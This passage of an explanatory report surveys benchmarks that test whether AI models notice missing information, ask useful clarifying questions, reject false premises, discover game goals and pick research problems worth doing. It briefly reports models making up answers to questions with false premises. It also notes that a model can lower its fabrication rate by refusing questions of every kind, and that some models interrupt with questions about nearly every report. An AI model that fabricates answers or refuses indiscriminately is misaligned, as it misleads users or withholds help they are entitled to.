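The scoring rule also penalizes a sensible alternative to asking. A model could reply that a bicycle travelling at *v* feet per minute travels at *v*/5 inches per second. This is correct for any speed and shows the user which number to supply, but it would count as a failure because it isn't a question.

Huang and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, one on the answers alone and the other on the answers and the reasoning that led to them. On MATH 500, the answers-only copy asked for 78% of the missing premises and solved 73% of the complete problems. The copy trained on reasoning solved more of the complete problems (81%) but asked for only 57% of the missing premises.

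The researchers see this as a conflict between learning to reason at length and learning to ask. If they are right, training may improve solving while weakening formulating, which would bear on whether they are separate skills. But the copy trained on reasoning also had fewer false alarms (1% against 4%), so it may just have been less likely to ask about anything.

### Underspecified software tasks

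An underspecified task lacks information needed to understand the request. Programmers receive many tasks like this, such as a bug report that a page "doesn't work".

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested six models on 500 real reports from open-source software projects, under three conditions. In the first, the model read the full report. In the second, it read a shortened version and could not ask questions. In the third, it read the shortened version and had to question a simulated user, another language model with access to the full report. The same software tests checked the repairs in every condition, so the researchers could measure how much of the lost performance the questions recovered.

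Every model did better when it could ask questions, but none did as well as with the full report. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of asking, because the simulated user could also tell the model which files needed changing if asked.

In a separate experiment, the models received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask anything. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. Some of the results were:

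| Model and encouragement to ask | Asked about a shortened report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, all three levels | 0% | 0% |

With moderate encouragement, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama had the same detection rate. But Llama asked questions about nearly every report, full or shortened, so its questions are almost no evidence that it noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder never chose to ask, although it got a lot of useful information when the earlier experiment forced it to ask.

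Some apparent misses may have been reasonable. A programmer can often find a missing detail in the code, and the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. In the experiment where models had to ask questions, Sonnet 4 asked roughly four per report and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, and both got a similar amount of information. A test that expects a question about every shortened report penalises a model that could have found the answer on its own.

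Vijayvargiya and colleagues shortened complete reports instead of using reports that were vague to begin with. Naturally vague reports have no complete version to compare with, so nobody could tell whether a question had recovered the right information. This choice makes the test somewhat less realistic. Naturally vague reports contain more error messages and code snippets than the shortened ones, and real users may be less patient than a simulated one.

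*Asking What Matters* (2026) controls more closely which information is missing. It labels the kinds of information in each of the same 500 reports, then removes chosen kinds to make three incomplete versions of each report. This makes it possible to compare how much each kind matters. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 versions by hand.

Missing context also causes trouble outside programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The prompts normally specify each task precisely, but the researchers acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what to do. They therefore cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result.

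Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the shortened prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 could not ask for clarification, so the experiment tested whether it could infer what the client wanted. The experiment didn't measure how much the same cuts would have affected a human professional's work.

### Questions with a false premise

A tester can also put a false premise in a question. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on people's own devices with 110 such questions, such as ones asking for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model corrected the premise or declined to answer only 31% of the time, and otherwise made up an answer. It declined only 0.7% of 150 sound questions.

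Of two comparable small models, Gemma made up answers to about 26% of the false-premise questions and Llama to about 13%. These rates are much lower, but a model can also get a low rate by refusing questions of every kind, so a fair comparison needs each model's false-alarm rate.

False-alarm rates also depend on the kind of defect. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models checked software requirements for completeness with a median false-alarm rate of 9%, which was fairly stable from run to run. The rate varied much more when they checked for ambiguity. It is usually easier to agree that a requirement leaves something out than that a reader might misunderstand it.

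Judges can score these tests fairly reliably if the rule is clear. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests 20 models that answer questions about images, in conversations that include false claims about what an object is, what it looks like or where it is. A response counts as a correction if it says the claim is wrong or clearly repairs it. Two people labelled 360 responses by this rule, and their agreement with two automatic judges was above 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

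It can be hard to decide whether a question's premise is false. FalseQA, a public dataset of questions with false premises, included "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" twice, once as answerable and once as unanswerable. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), which used the dataset to study why models answer unanswerable questions, had to reword one copy. The question will probably seem absurd to someone who pictures a single candle, but perhaps not to someone who pictures lighting a fire at one end of a field while putting one out at the other.

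False-premise tests come closer than ordinary benchmarks to testing for errors of the third kind. A tester could give a system the request from Kimball's corrosion engineer and reward it for asking how he got his numbers. But the tester can write this test only because someone has already found the mistake.

### When a question is worth asking

Detection and false-alarm rates don't show how many questions a system *should* ask, because that depends on what questions and mistakes cost.

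Suppose the shop manager asks an AI system for a list of customers who have left, but forgets to give the definition of leaving she has in mind. The system's best guess, three months without a purchase, has an 80% chance of being right. If it is wrong, redoing the work will take 10 hours. Asking her takes half an hour, counting the delay and her attention.

Guessing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours, so the system should ask. More generally, let *p* be the probability that the best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

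*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

Here *c*/*L* is 0.5/10, or 5%, so the system should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If a wrong guess took only one hour to fix, *c*/*L* would rise to 50%, and the system should go ahead with its guess.

The manager might also be too busy to give a useful answer. If the chance of getting one is *q*, and the system otherwise sticks with its guess, asking is worthwhile when *qpL* > *c*. With *q* at 60%, the question saves 1.2 hours on average, which is still more than the time it takes to ask. This expected saving is the value of the information, and a tester could also use it to score the question.

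Searching for the answer before asking may be better still. Suppose the system can search the shop's old reports in six minutes, with a 70% chance of finding her definition. If it asks only when the search fails, the expected time is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 hours, half the time for asking straight away. This is why it makes sense to explore the code before questioning the user.

The same reasoning can show how a pair of rates would affect a user. Suppose someone sends a model 100 software reports, of which 20 are incomplete, and each interruption takes five minutes. The next table uses the rates from *Ambig-SWE* and generously assumes that the model always gets the missing information when it asks.

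| Model or rule | Interruptions | Gaps missed | Total cost if a missed gap costs 60 minutes | Total cost if it costs 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 37.4 | 1.8 | 295 minutes | 223 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18.8 | 3.6 | 310 minutes | 166 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 94.2 | 1.8 | 579 minutes | 507 minutes |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |
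| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 1,200 minutes | 400 minutes |

Sonnet 3.5 does slightly better when a missed gap wastes an hour, because it misses fewer gaps. Sonnet 4 does clearly better when a missed gap wastes 20 minutes, because it interrupts half as often. The two models do equally well when a missed gap wastes about ten times as much time as an interruption. Llama does worse than always asking at both 20 minutes and an hour, despite its 91% detection rate.

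The paper reports an accuracy of 89% for Sonnet 4 and 84% for Sonnet 3.5, but Sonnet 4 may not always be the better choice. A needless question and a missed gap count equally in the accuracy figure, though few users would consider them equally bad. The figure also depends on the experiment's even mixture of full and shortened reports, whereas a real user's reports might nearly all be complete.

### Games that don't explain how to win

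If the goal is removed from a mathematics problem, the system can only ask or guess what it is, but in a game it can find out by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of games whose goals the player must discover. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do, or what completes a level. The official prompt says only that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

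The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that knowing about other games helps as little as possible. The first level is an easy tutorial. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI system used, *a*, with the number used by a typical person who completed the same level, *h*. The score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above the human standard. For example, if the person used 10 actions, a system that uses 20 actions scores 25%, and one that uses 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so a system that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

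Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. It also means a low score could come from either failing to discover the goal or discovering it slowly.

At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the second harness and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also with the provider's harness. The winner of a separate competition, whose winning entries were open source and could run offline, scored 72.56%.

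The gap between the two harnesses shows that the score measures more than discovering goals. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two changes tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". A model that does badly with the standard harness may have worked out the goal and then lost track of it.

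A paired comparison, like the one between full and shortened software reports, would separate these causes better. *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of discovery games, compares a model's progress with and without the rules. If a model plays well only when it has the rules, its weakness is in discovering them. If it plays badly either way, the problem is probably something else, such as planning or memory.

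### Inferring a goal and choosing one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "Goal-Setting" among the abilities it tests, and describes it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. The games test only part of this, because each game's designer has already decided what counts as winning, and the game moves to the next level when the player achieves it. A player who instead arranges the blocks into a beautiful pattern scores nothing. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals".

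Inferring a hidden goal is still a useful skill. New employees often have to work out from a few hints what their manager wants, and a system that can do this needs less supervision. But a system could be excellent at this and still be unable to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

The software tests have a similar limit. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* answers only from the original report, and otherwise replies that it doesn't have the information. Suppose the report is a request for a new export button, and the model asks whether anyone would use it. This could be the most valuable question in the exchange, but the report probably doesn't discuss it, so the model would use up a turn and get no useful answer.

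A model fails the mathematics test if it makes up a missing goal. That is fair if a user had a particular question in mind and left it out. But a scientist with a table of measurements and no question has to make one up, and the test can't distinguish a good made-up question from a bad one.

All these tests reward a system for recovering a formulation that someone else already had. The customer list example worked because the manager had a definition of leaving in mind. At the start of the project, when she knew only that sales were falling, she had no definition to recover. If a system had asked her how long a customer must stay away to count as having left, she might have replied, "I don't know, what would you suggest?" The system would then have to propose a definition and explain why it suits the shop, and a grader would have no existing definition to compare it with.

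## Scoring a question by how much its answer would change beliefs

A tester can score an AI system's question without a reference question to compare it with, by waiting for the answer and seeing how much people learn from it. Suppose the shop manager thinks sales have an even chance of recovering by Christmas. Learning whether her main rival is about to close would probably change that estimate a lot, while learning what colour the rival is painting its shopfront wouldn't change it at all.

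The value of information measures this difference. For the customer list, it was the number of hours saved, but forecasting researchers usually define it as how much they expect an answer to reduce uncertainty about a target question, such as whether sales will recover.

### Value in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p* is the probability that the answer to the target question is yes, its entropy is

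*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, and it falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Now suppose someone proposes a second question, which has a probability *q* of a yes. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the target after a yes, and *p*₀ the probability after a no. The value of information is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

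VOI = *H*(*p*) − [*qH*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀)].

For the manager, *p* is 0.5. If the two answers are equally likely, and a yes would raise her estimate to 0.8 while a no would lower it to 0.2, either answer would reduce her uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.722 bits. The question is therefore worth about 0.278 bits. If the answers would move her estimate only to 0.55 or 0.45, the question is worth about 0.007 bits. The first question moves her estimate six times as far but is worth nearly forty times as much, because for small changes the value grows roughly with the square of the change.

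An answer that would change beliefs a lot adds little to a question's score if it is very unlikely. Suppose a yes would make the manager 99% sure that sales will recover, but there is only a 1% chance of a yes. A no would then lower her estimate from 50% to about 49.5%, because the estimates after the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one. The question scores only about 0.009 bits.

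A tester can calculate this exactly in a closed guessing game. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) describes a game in which one model questions another to find a hidden item. With 64 equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and an answer that rules out half of them removes 1 bit. Questions about the real world don't come with a list of candidates, so the tester needs another source for the probabilities.

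### Asking forecasters what they would think

The probabilities can come from people. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters" (people who are unusually good at forecasting) about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would change the interviewees' estimates, and turned the replies into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. These estimates supplied every probability in the formula, so the researchers could calculate a value for each question.

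Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues point out that popular questions are often important in themselves rather than as signs of something else.

This difference is large, but it comes from only eight people, who made some very quick judgements about remote possibilities. They were also predicting what they would think, and people may react differently when an event happens.

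### From a question to a market price

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses betting prices instead. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that costs 24 cents and pays a dollar implies a probability of about 24%. The researchers used 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, one of these markets, as targets. They call a subquestion whose answer should change beliefs about the target a "crux".

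The test has four steps:

1. A model receives a target question, a period of up to 30 days, and up to ten news articles from before the period. It can't search the web.
2. It writes one yes-or-no question that should be settled within the period and help to predict the target. The instructions forbid repeating the target with an earlier deadline.
3. A second model searches the news to find out how and when the question was settled, and a third checks the time.
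4. The researchers compare the target's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after.

People who checked a sample of the results agreed with the second model about both the answer and the time in 92.6% of cases.

If the price moves from *p* to *p*′, the score in bits is

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)].

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the price doesn't move, and otherwise positive.

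### Why a single question can't be scored

The formula for the value of information averages over both possible answers, but only one of them happens. Suppose a target stands at 50%, and a model generates a question with a 25% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the price to 80%, and a no would lower it to 40%, so the question is worth 0.091 bits. But a score based on the actual price movement would be 0.278 bits after a yes and 0.029 bits after a no. Neither score matches the question's value, and nobody can observe how the price would have moved after the other answer.

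If the model asks 100 questions like this, about 25 will get a yes and 75 a no, so the average score will be about 0.25 × 0.278 + 0.75 × 0.029 = 0.091. The errors cancel out over many questions, so the method can estimate the average value of a model's questions but not the value of any single one.

This works only if prices are right on average, so that traders can't predict whether the next piece of news will raise or lower prices. Dai and colleagues checked 2,088 price changes and found that the average price after an answer was very close to the price before it.

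They could also have subtracted the entropy after each answer from the entropy before it, which gives the same result on average. But that measure can be negative for a single answer, even an informative one. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, the election becomes less certain, so the reduction in entropy is −0.53 bits, while the KL divergence is 0.74 bits.

### Eight models against random timing

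The researchers compared the models with two baselines. The random baseline is the average score for a moment picked at random from the period, so it reflects the market's ordinary movement. The hindsight ceiling is the score for the best possible moment, which no model could reliably identify in advance.

| Model or baseline | Score in bits | 95% confidence interval | Score using change in entropy |
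|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.011 |
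| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hindsight ceiling | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 0.199 |

The best score is equivalent to asking questions whose answers move a 50% estimate to about 57% or 43%. The score for random timing is equivalent to a move to 55% or 45%. Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested eight models. The newest models weren't included because they may have learned from their training data how events turned out after September 2025.

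The last column is another reason not to rely on the ranking. When the researchers used the change in entropy, no model significantly beat random timing, and GPT-5.4 fell behind the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They prefer the KL divergence because it is usually less noisy when prices move only a little, as most of these did, so the first column deserves more trust. But the two measures should agree in the long run, so their disagreement suggests that 293 questions are too few to rank the models precisely.

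Across the eight models, CruxBench scores correlated at 0.90 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The models also range from one whose training data ends in 2021 to some of the best of early 2026, so their age alone could explain much of the correlation.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the questions themselves are useful. Three other models predicted each target from the news articles alone, and then again after learning one crux and its answer. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the three models' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from each of the eight models reduced the error, and those from higher-scoring models tended to reduce it more.

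This experiment is important because a question's subject affects the main score only through when the question is settled. A model that asked about the weather would get full credit if the answer happened to arrive just as the market jumped. Over many questions, such luck should bring a model only the random baseline. But a model that knows when important news is due could beat the baseline by asking an irrelevant question that is settled the same day.

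There is also little sign that the answers matched the final outcomes. When the target happened, 32.4% of the cruxes had been answered yes, compared with 29.5% when it didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap may understate how informative the questions were, because a yes can also be evidence against the target. For the top three models, the gap was 11 to 12 percentage points, but none of these results was clearly different from zero on its own.

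About 64% of the cruxes were answered no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. Deadlines often pass without any news, so the price movement around them is mostly noise.

### Vague questions and late answers

Some cruxes never got a clear answer. For example, "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is relevant to a recession, but people could argue indefinitely about what counts as weakness. Dai and colleagues gave such questions a score of zero instead of leaving them out.

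Suppose a model writes a clear question for 100 targets, where it predicts the answer will change beliefs a lot, and a vague question for the other 193. If the clear questions average 0.030 bits and the researchers ignore the vague ones, the model scores 0.030, nearly twice the best real result. Counting the vague questions as zeros lowers the score to 0.010.

The rule is a little harsh, because a question can also go unanswered for lack of records. Half of the 50 failures the researchers examined came from missing data, such as daily revenue figures that nobody had archived. But between 86% and 95% of each model's questions were answered, so the effect on the scores is probably small.

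Even among clear questions, a small change in what counts as a yes can make a large difference. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one target question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested *and* charged.

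On 25 October the French authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's question scored only 0.002 bits.

This is a fair result for someone who follows the news, because the charges told them little new. But someone cut off from the news who could ask only one question might have found DeepSeek's just as useful. The score therefore depends on what traders already know when the answer arrives, as well as on how well the model understood the theft.

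### A problem that only one of two models can solve

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) also scores questions by what their answers reveal, in this case a difference between two AI models. The model being tested, the "asker", has to write a mathematics problem that exactly one of two "solvers" gets right, so the difficulty has to fall between the solvers' abilities. One solver wouldn't be enough, because the asker could always set it a trivial or impossible problem.

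The asker sets four practice problems for two solvers, reads a summary of how each approached them, and then writes a final problem. A separate model solves the final problem three times, and its answer becomes the ground truth only if all three attempts agree. The asker succeeds if exactly one of the two solvers gives the same answer. The researchers used 20 solvers, which make 190 pairs, and each asker faced every pair ten times.

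Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, at 44.9%. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro both reached about 37%, Qwen3.5-4B 27.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 25.2%. The weaker askers failed mainly by writing problems that both solvers could do.

A problem that both solvers get right gives little information about which one is stronger. When only one solver succeeded on a problem from Gemini 3.1 Pro, that solver was the stronger one in about 91% of cases. For someone who had no idea which was stronger, that result would provide about 0.57 bits of information. This estimate is slightly high because the researchers used the same ten problems to decide which solver was stronger.

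The test also measures how well the asker diagnoses two particular solvers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote problems without practice rounds, its success rate fell to 16.3%. One session shows how practice helps. Gemini asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never have an A immediately followed by a B. The larger solver correctly answered 2,584, but the smaller one answered 1,393. For its final problem, Gemini asked the same question about six-letter strings of A, B, C and D, and the smaller solver failed again. Finding and reusing this weakness took some insight into the solver but very little originality.

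The asker also needs to be good at mathematics and able to word a problem clearly. The length of the solution can matter too, because a solver that runs out of space before finishing usually counts as wrong. A tedious problem may therefore separate a concise solver from a long-winded one.

Pratt and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B only to write these problems, using solvers no better than itself and never rewarding it for correct answers of its own. It became slightly better at solving competition problems, with average accuracy rising by about one to three percentage points on three benchmarks and falling by less than one point on a fourth. This suggests some overlap between asking and solving, but that is likely in this task because the instructions tell the asker to work out a solution to every problem it drafts.

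### Questions that change the target

The value of information is defined only once someone has chosen a target and given it a probability. CruxBench supplies the target question and its deadline, so it tests whether a model can find informative subquestions but not whether it can choose what to forecast.

The choice of target matters most for questions that change the problem itself. Suppose the laboratory with the tomato-disease model sets the target "Will the model reach 90% accuracy by spring?" Asking whether a better diagnosis would save any plants then has almost no value, because the answer hardly affects the model's accuracy. Yet asking it could have kept the laboratory from wasting its spring. If the target were "How many plants will we save?", the same question would be very valuable. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of every other question depends on the chosen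 outcome.

A question can also be useful before anyone answers it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how a forecaster might hear someone else's question and realise that their own picture of the situation lacks an important factor. They might then add that factor, even if they disagree about how likely it is. The prices in CruxBench can't reflect this benefit because the traders never see the models' questions.

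A tester could instead compare people's estimates before and after they hear a question. But a good question often makes people less certain. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that sales will recover, then drops to 60% when someone asks whether her lease runs out in November. Her entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the question would get a negative score if the tester measured the reduction in entropy. Under KL divergence it would score 0.45 bits, but so would a misleading question that lowered her estimate by the same amount for no good reason. CruxBench avoids this problem because market prices are right on average, but one person's reaction to a question may not be.

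### Informative answers that don't matter

An answer can also greatly change beliefs about something unimportant. One of the targets in CruxBench was whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. The announcement of the group's return settled questions from four models, and each question scored 0.50 bits, nearly four times as much as the best question about the Louvre. A question about a recession would have to move its market just as sharply to get the same score. Dai and colleagues removed some trivial targets, such as whether Donald Trump would say a particular word, but they selected the rest mainly for trading volume, duration and uncertainty.

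Bits also don't measure what an answer is worth to someone making a decision. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives the example of a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella costs $5 in inconvenience, and getting caught in the rain without one costs $50. Always taking the umbrella costs $5, while a perfect forecast would bring the average cost down to $1.50, so the forecast is worth $3.50. It removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If all the costs were a hundred times higher, the forecast would be worth $350 but would still remove 0.88 bits.

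Now suppose a less reliable forecast would move the chance of rain to either 20% or 40%, with equal probability. That forecast is worth about 0.035 bits, more than twice the best average on CruxBench. But it is worth nothing in dollars, because the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* similarly says that what someone would pay to know whether a used car needs repairs depends on whether they think they could buy it.

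There are still good reasons to use bits. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in at least one decision problem. Entropy is valid because it matches the value of news to a forecaster whose pay depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) found more broadly that, for investors who fear ruin and can choose among a wide range of investments, the expected fall in entropy ranks sources of information correctly whatever the investors' preferences or wealth. The shop manager has only a few options, so this ranking may not hold for her.

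Another approach is to measure importance separately. *SAILOR* (2026) describes a system that asks for missing values in an optimisation problem. It scores each question by multiplying the expected fall in entropy by a weight, which ranges from 0.5 for an unimportant value to 1 for a very important one. A 0.8-bit question about an unimportant value would score 0.4, higher than a 0.3-bit question about a crucial one. A low enough minimum weight would reverse that order, so someone has to decide how much importance should count. The weight also measures only a value's importance to an optimisation problem that somebody has already posed.

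CruxBench still wouldn't test importance if models could choose their own targets but the scoring rule stayed the same. A model could choose "Will the home team win the coin toss?" as its target and ask whether the visiting captain will call the toss wrongly. The answer would provide a full bit of information about the target, nearly eight times the hindsight ceiling, but for most purposes a hundredth of a bit about a coming recession would be more useful.

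## Testing the choice of what to work on

Bits don't measure importance, so to test whether a system can choose a problem worth solving, a tester must first say what makes one choice better than another.

Researchers often mention three criteria for choosing a problem. A problem is important if solving it would matter a lot. It is tractable if the people available have a good chance of solving it with the time and money they have. It is novel if the solution would add to what people already know. These definitions don't specify how much weight each criterion should get, and changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking of problems.

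### Two experts and one budget

Suppose the laboratory with the tomato-disease model can take on only one of three projects. It could make the model less sensitive to backgrounds, find out how to get farmers to photograph their plants earlier, or try to detect disease with infrared cameras before any spots appear. Two experts score each project out of 10 on three criteria and agree on every score. Expert 1 gives importance 60% of the weight and the other two criteria 20% each. Expert 2 gives tractability 60% and the other two 20% each.

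| Project | Importance | Tractability | Novelty | Expert 1's total | Expert 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Earlier photographs | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Infrared cameras | 7 | 2 | 9 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Expert 1 ranks backgrounds last and Expert 2 ranks them first, but neither has made a mistake. Expert 1 may be planning the laboratory's next ten years, while Expert 2 may be supervising a student who has to finish in four months.

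The two experts could also disagree about whether to add the scores. If a tractability of 4 means a 40% chance of success, it makes more sense to multiply importance by that chance. This gives 2.7, 3.6 and 1.4, a different order from either expert's.

Real researchers disagree in this way too. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed seven researchers in quantum algorithms 15 pairs of research proposals each and asked them to choose one proposal from each pair. The team's system gave each proposal one set of scores on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth, and learned how each researcher turned those scores into a preference. Some researchers chose different proposals from the same pair, particularly when each proposal was better on some criteria. Giving the criteria different weights for different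 researchers couldn't explain every conflict, so the system also needed rules that applied only to certain kinds of proposal.

A test of choosing what to work on therefore needs labels for which choice was better, and these labels depend on their source. Testers have used experts' preferences, the attention a paper later received, and the results of trying the idea.

### Getting ten researchers to agree

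For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experts about proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The project came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail in real use.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They imagined choosing projects for two people with four months and $15,000 of computing a month each, which gives "tractable" a fairly definite meaning. Four researchers independently scored each set of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

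The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

| | Weak confidence | Medium confidence | Strong confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

At first, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. It reached 68% only among the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after talking. That figure comes from just 65 comparisons, so some of the difference from the 59% may be luck. But averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that the conversations did more than cancel out random errors.

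Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had a language model classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, as the two tomato experts did. In 5%, it was unclear how fully a proposal had to answer its question. The rest had other causes.

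### The choices that the filter removes

For the benchmark, the team kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, which serves as the human accuracy.

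The filter is sensible, because a label that experts reject half the time can't be used to tell a good judge from a bad one, but it also removes the contested choices. In the full dataset, 72% of all scores were 2s or 3s, so someone choosing between two such proposals would usually find them about equally good.

When experts are split over which proposal is better, the choice sometimes hardly matters because the proposals are about equal. But if they are split because they disagree about whether a technique will work, at least one of them is wrong, and choosing well could save months. A high score on the benchmark would show that a model can tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not that it can help with choices that split experts.

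The labels also come from very few people. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. The others' 77% agreement suggests that the labels don't just reflect two people's quirks, but a different group might weigh the criteria differently.

### Nineteen models, mostly guessing

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%, Opus 5 at 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41%. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 was above that range, and only narrowly.

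Even that may be too generous, because if 19 people tossed coins, the best of them would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in another version of the test, where it scored one proposal at a time. These improvements suggest some real skill, although both versions use the same pairs.

Some of the models' errors came from the order of the two proposals, which had nothing to do with research. Swapping the order changed the worst-affected model's estimates by an average of 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, but the models whose answers shifted most still tended to score lower.

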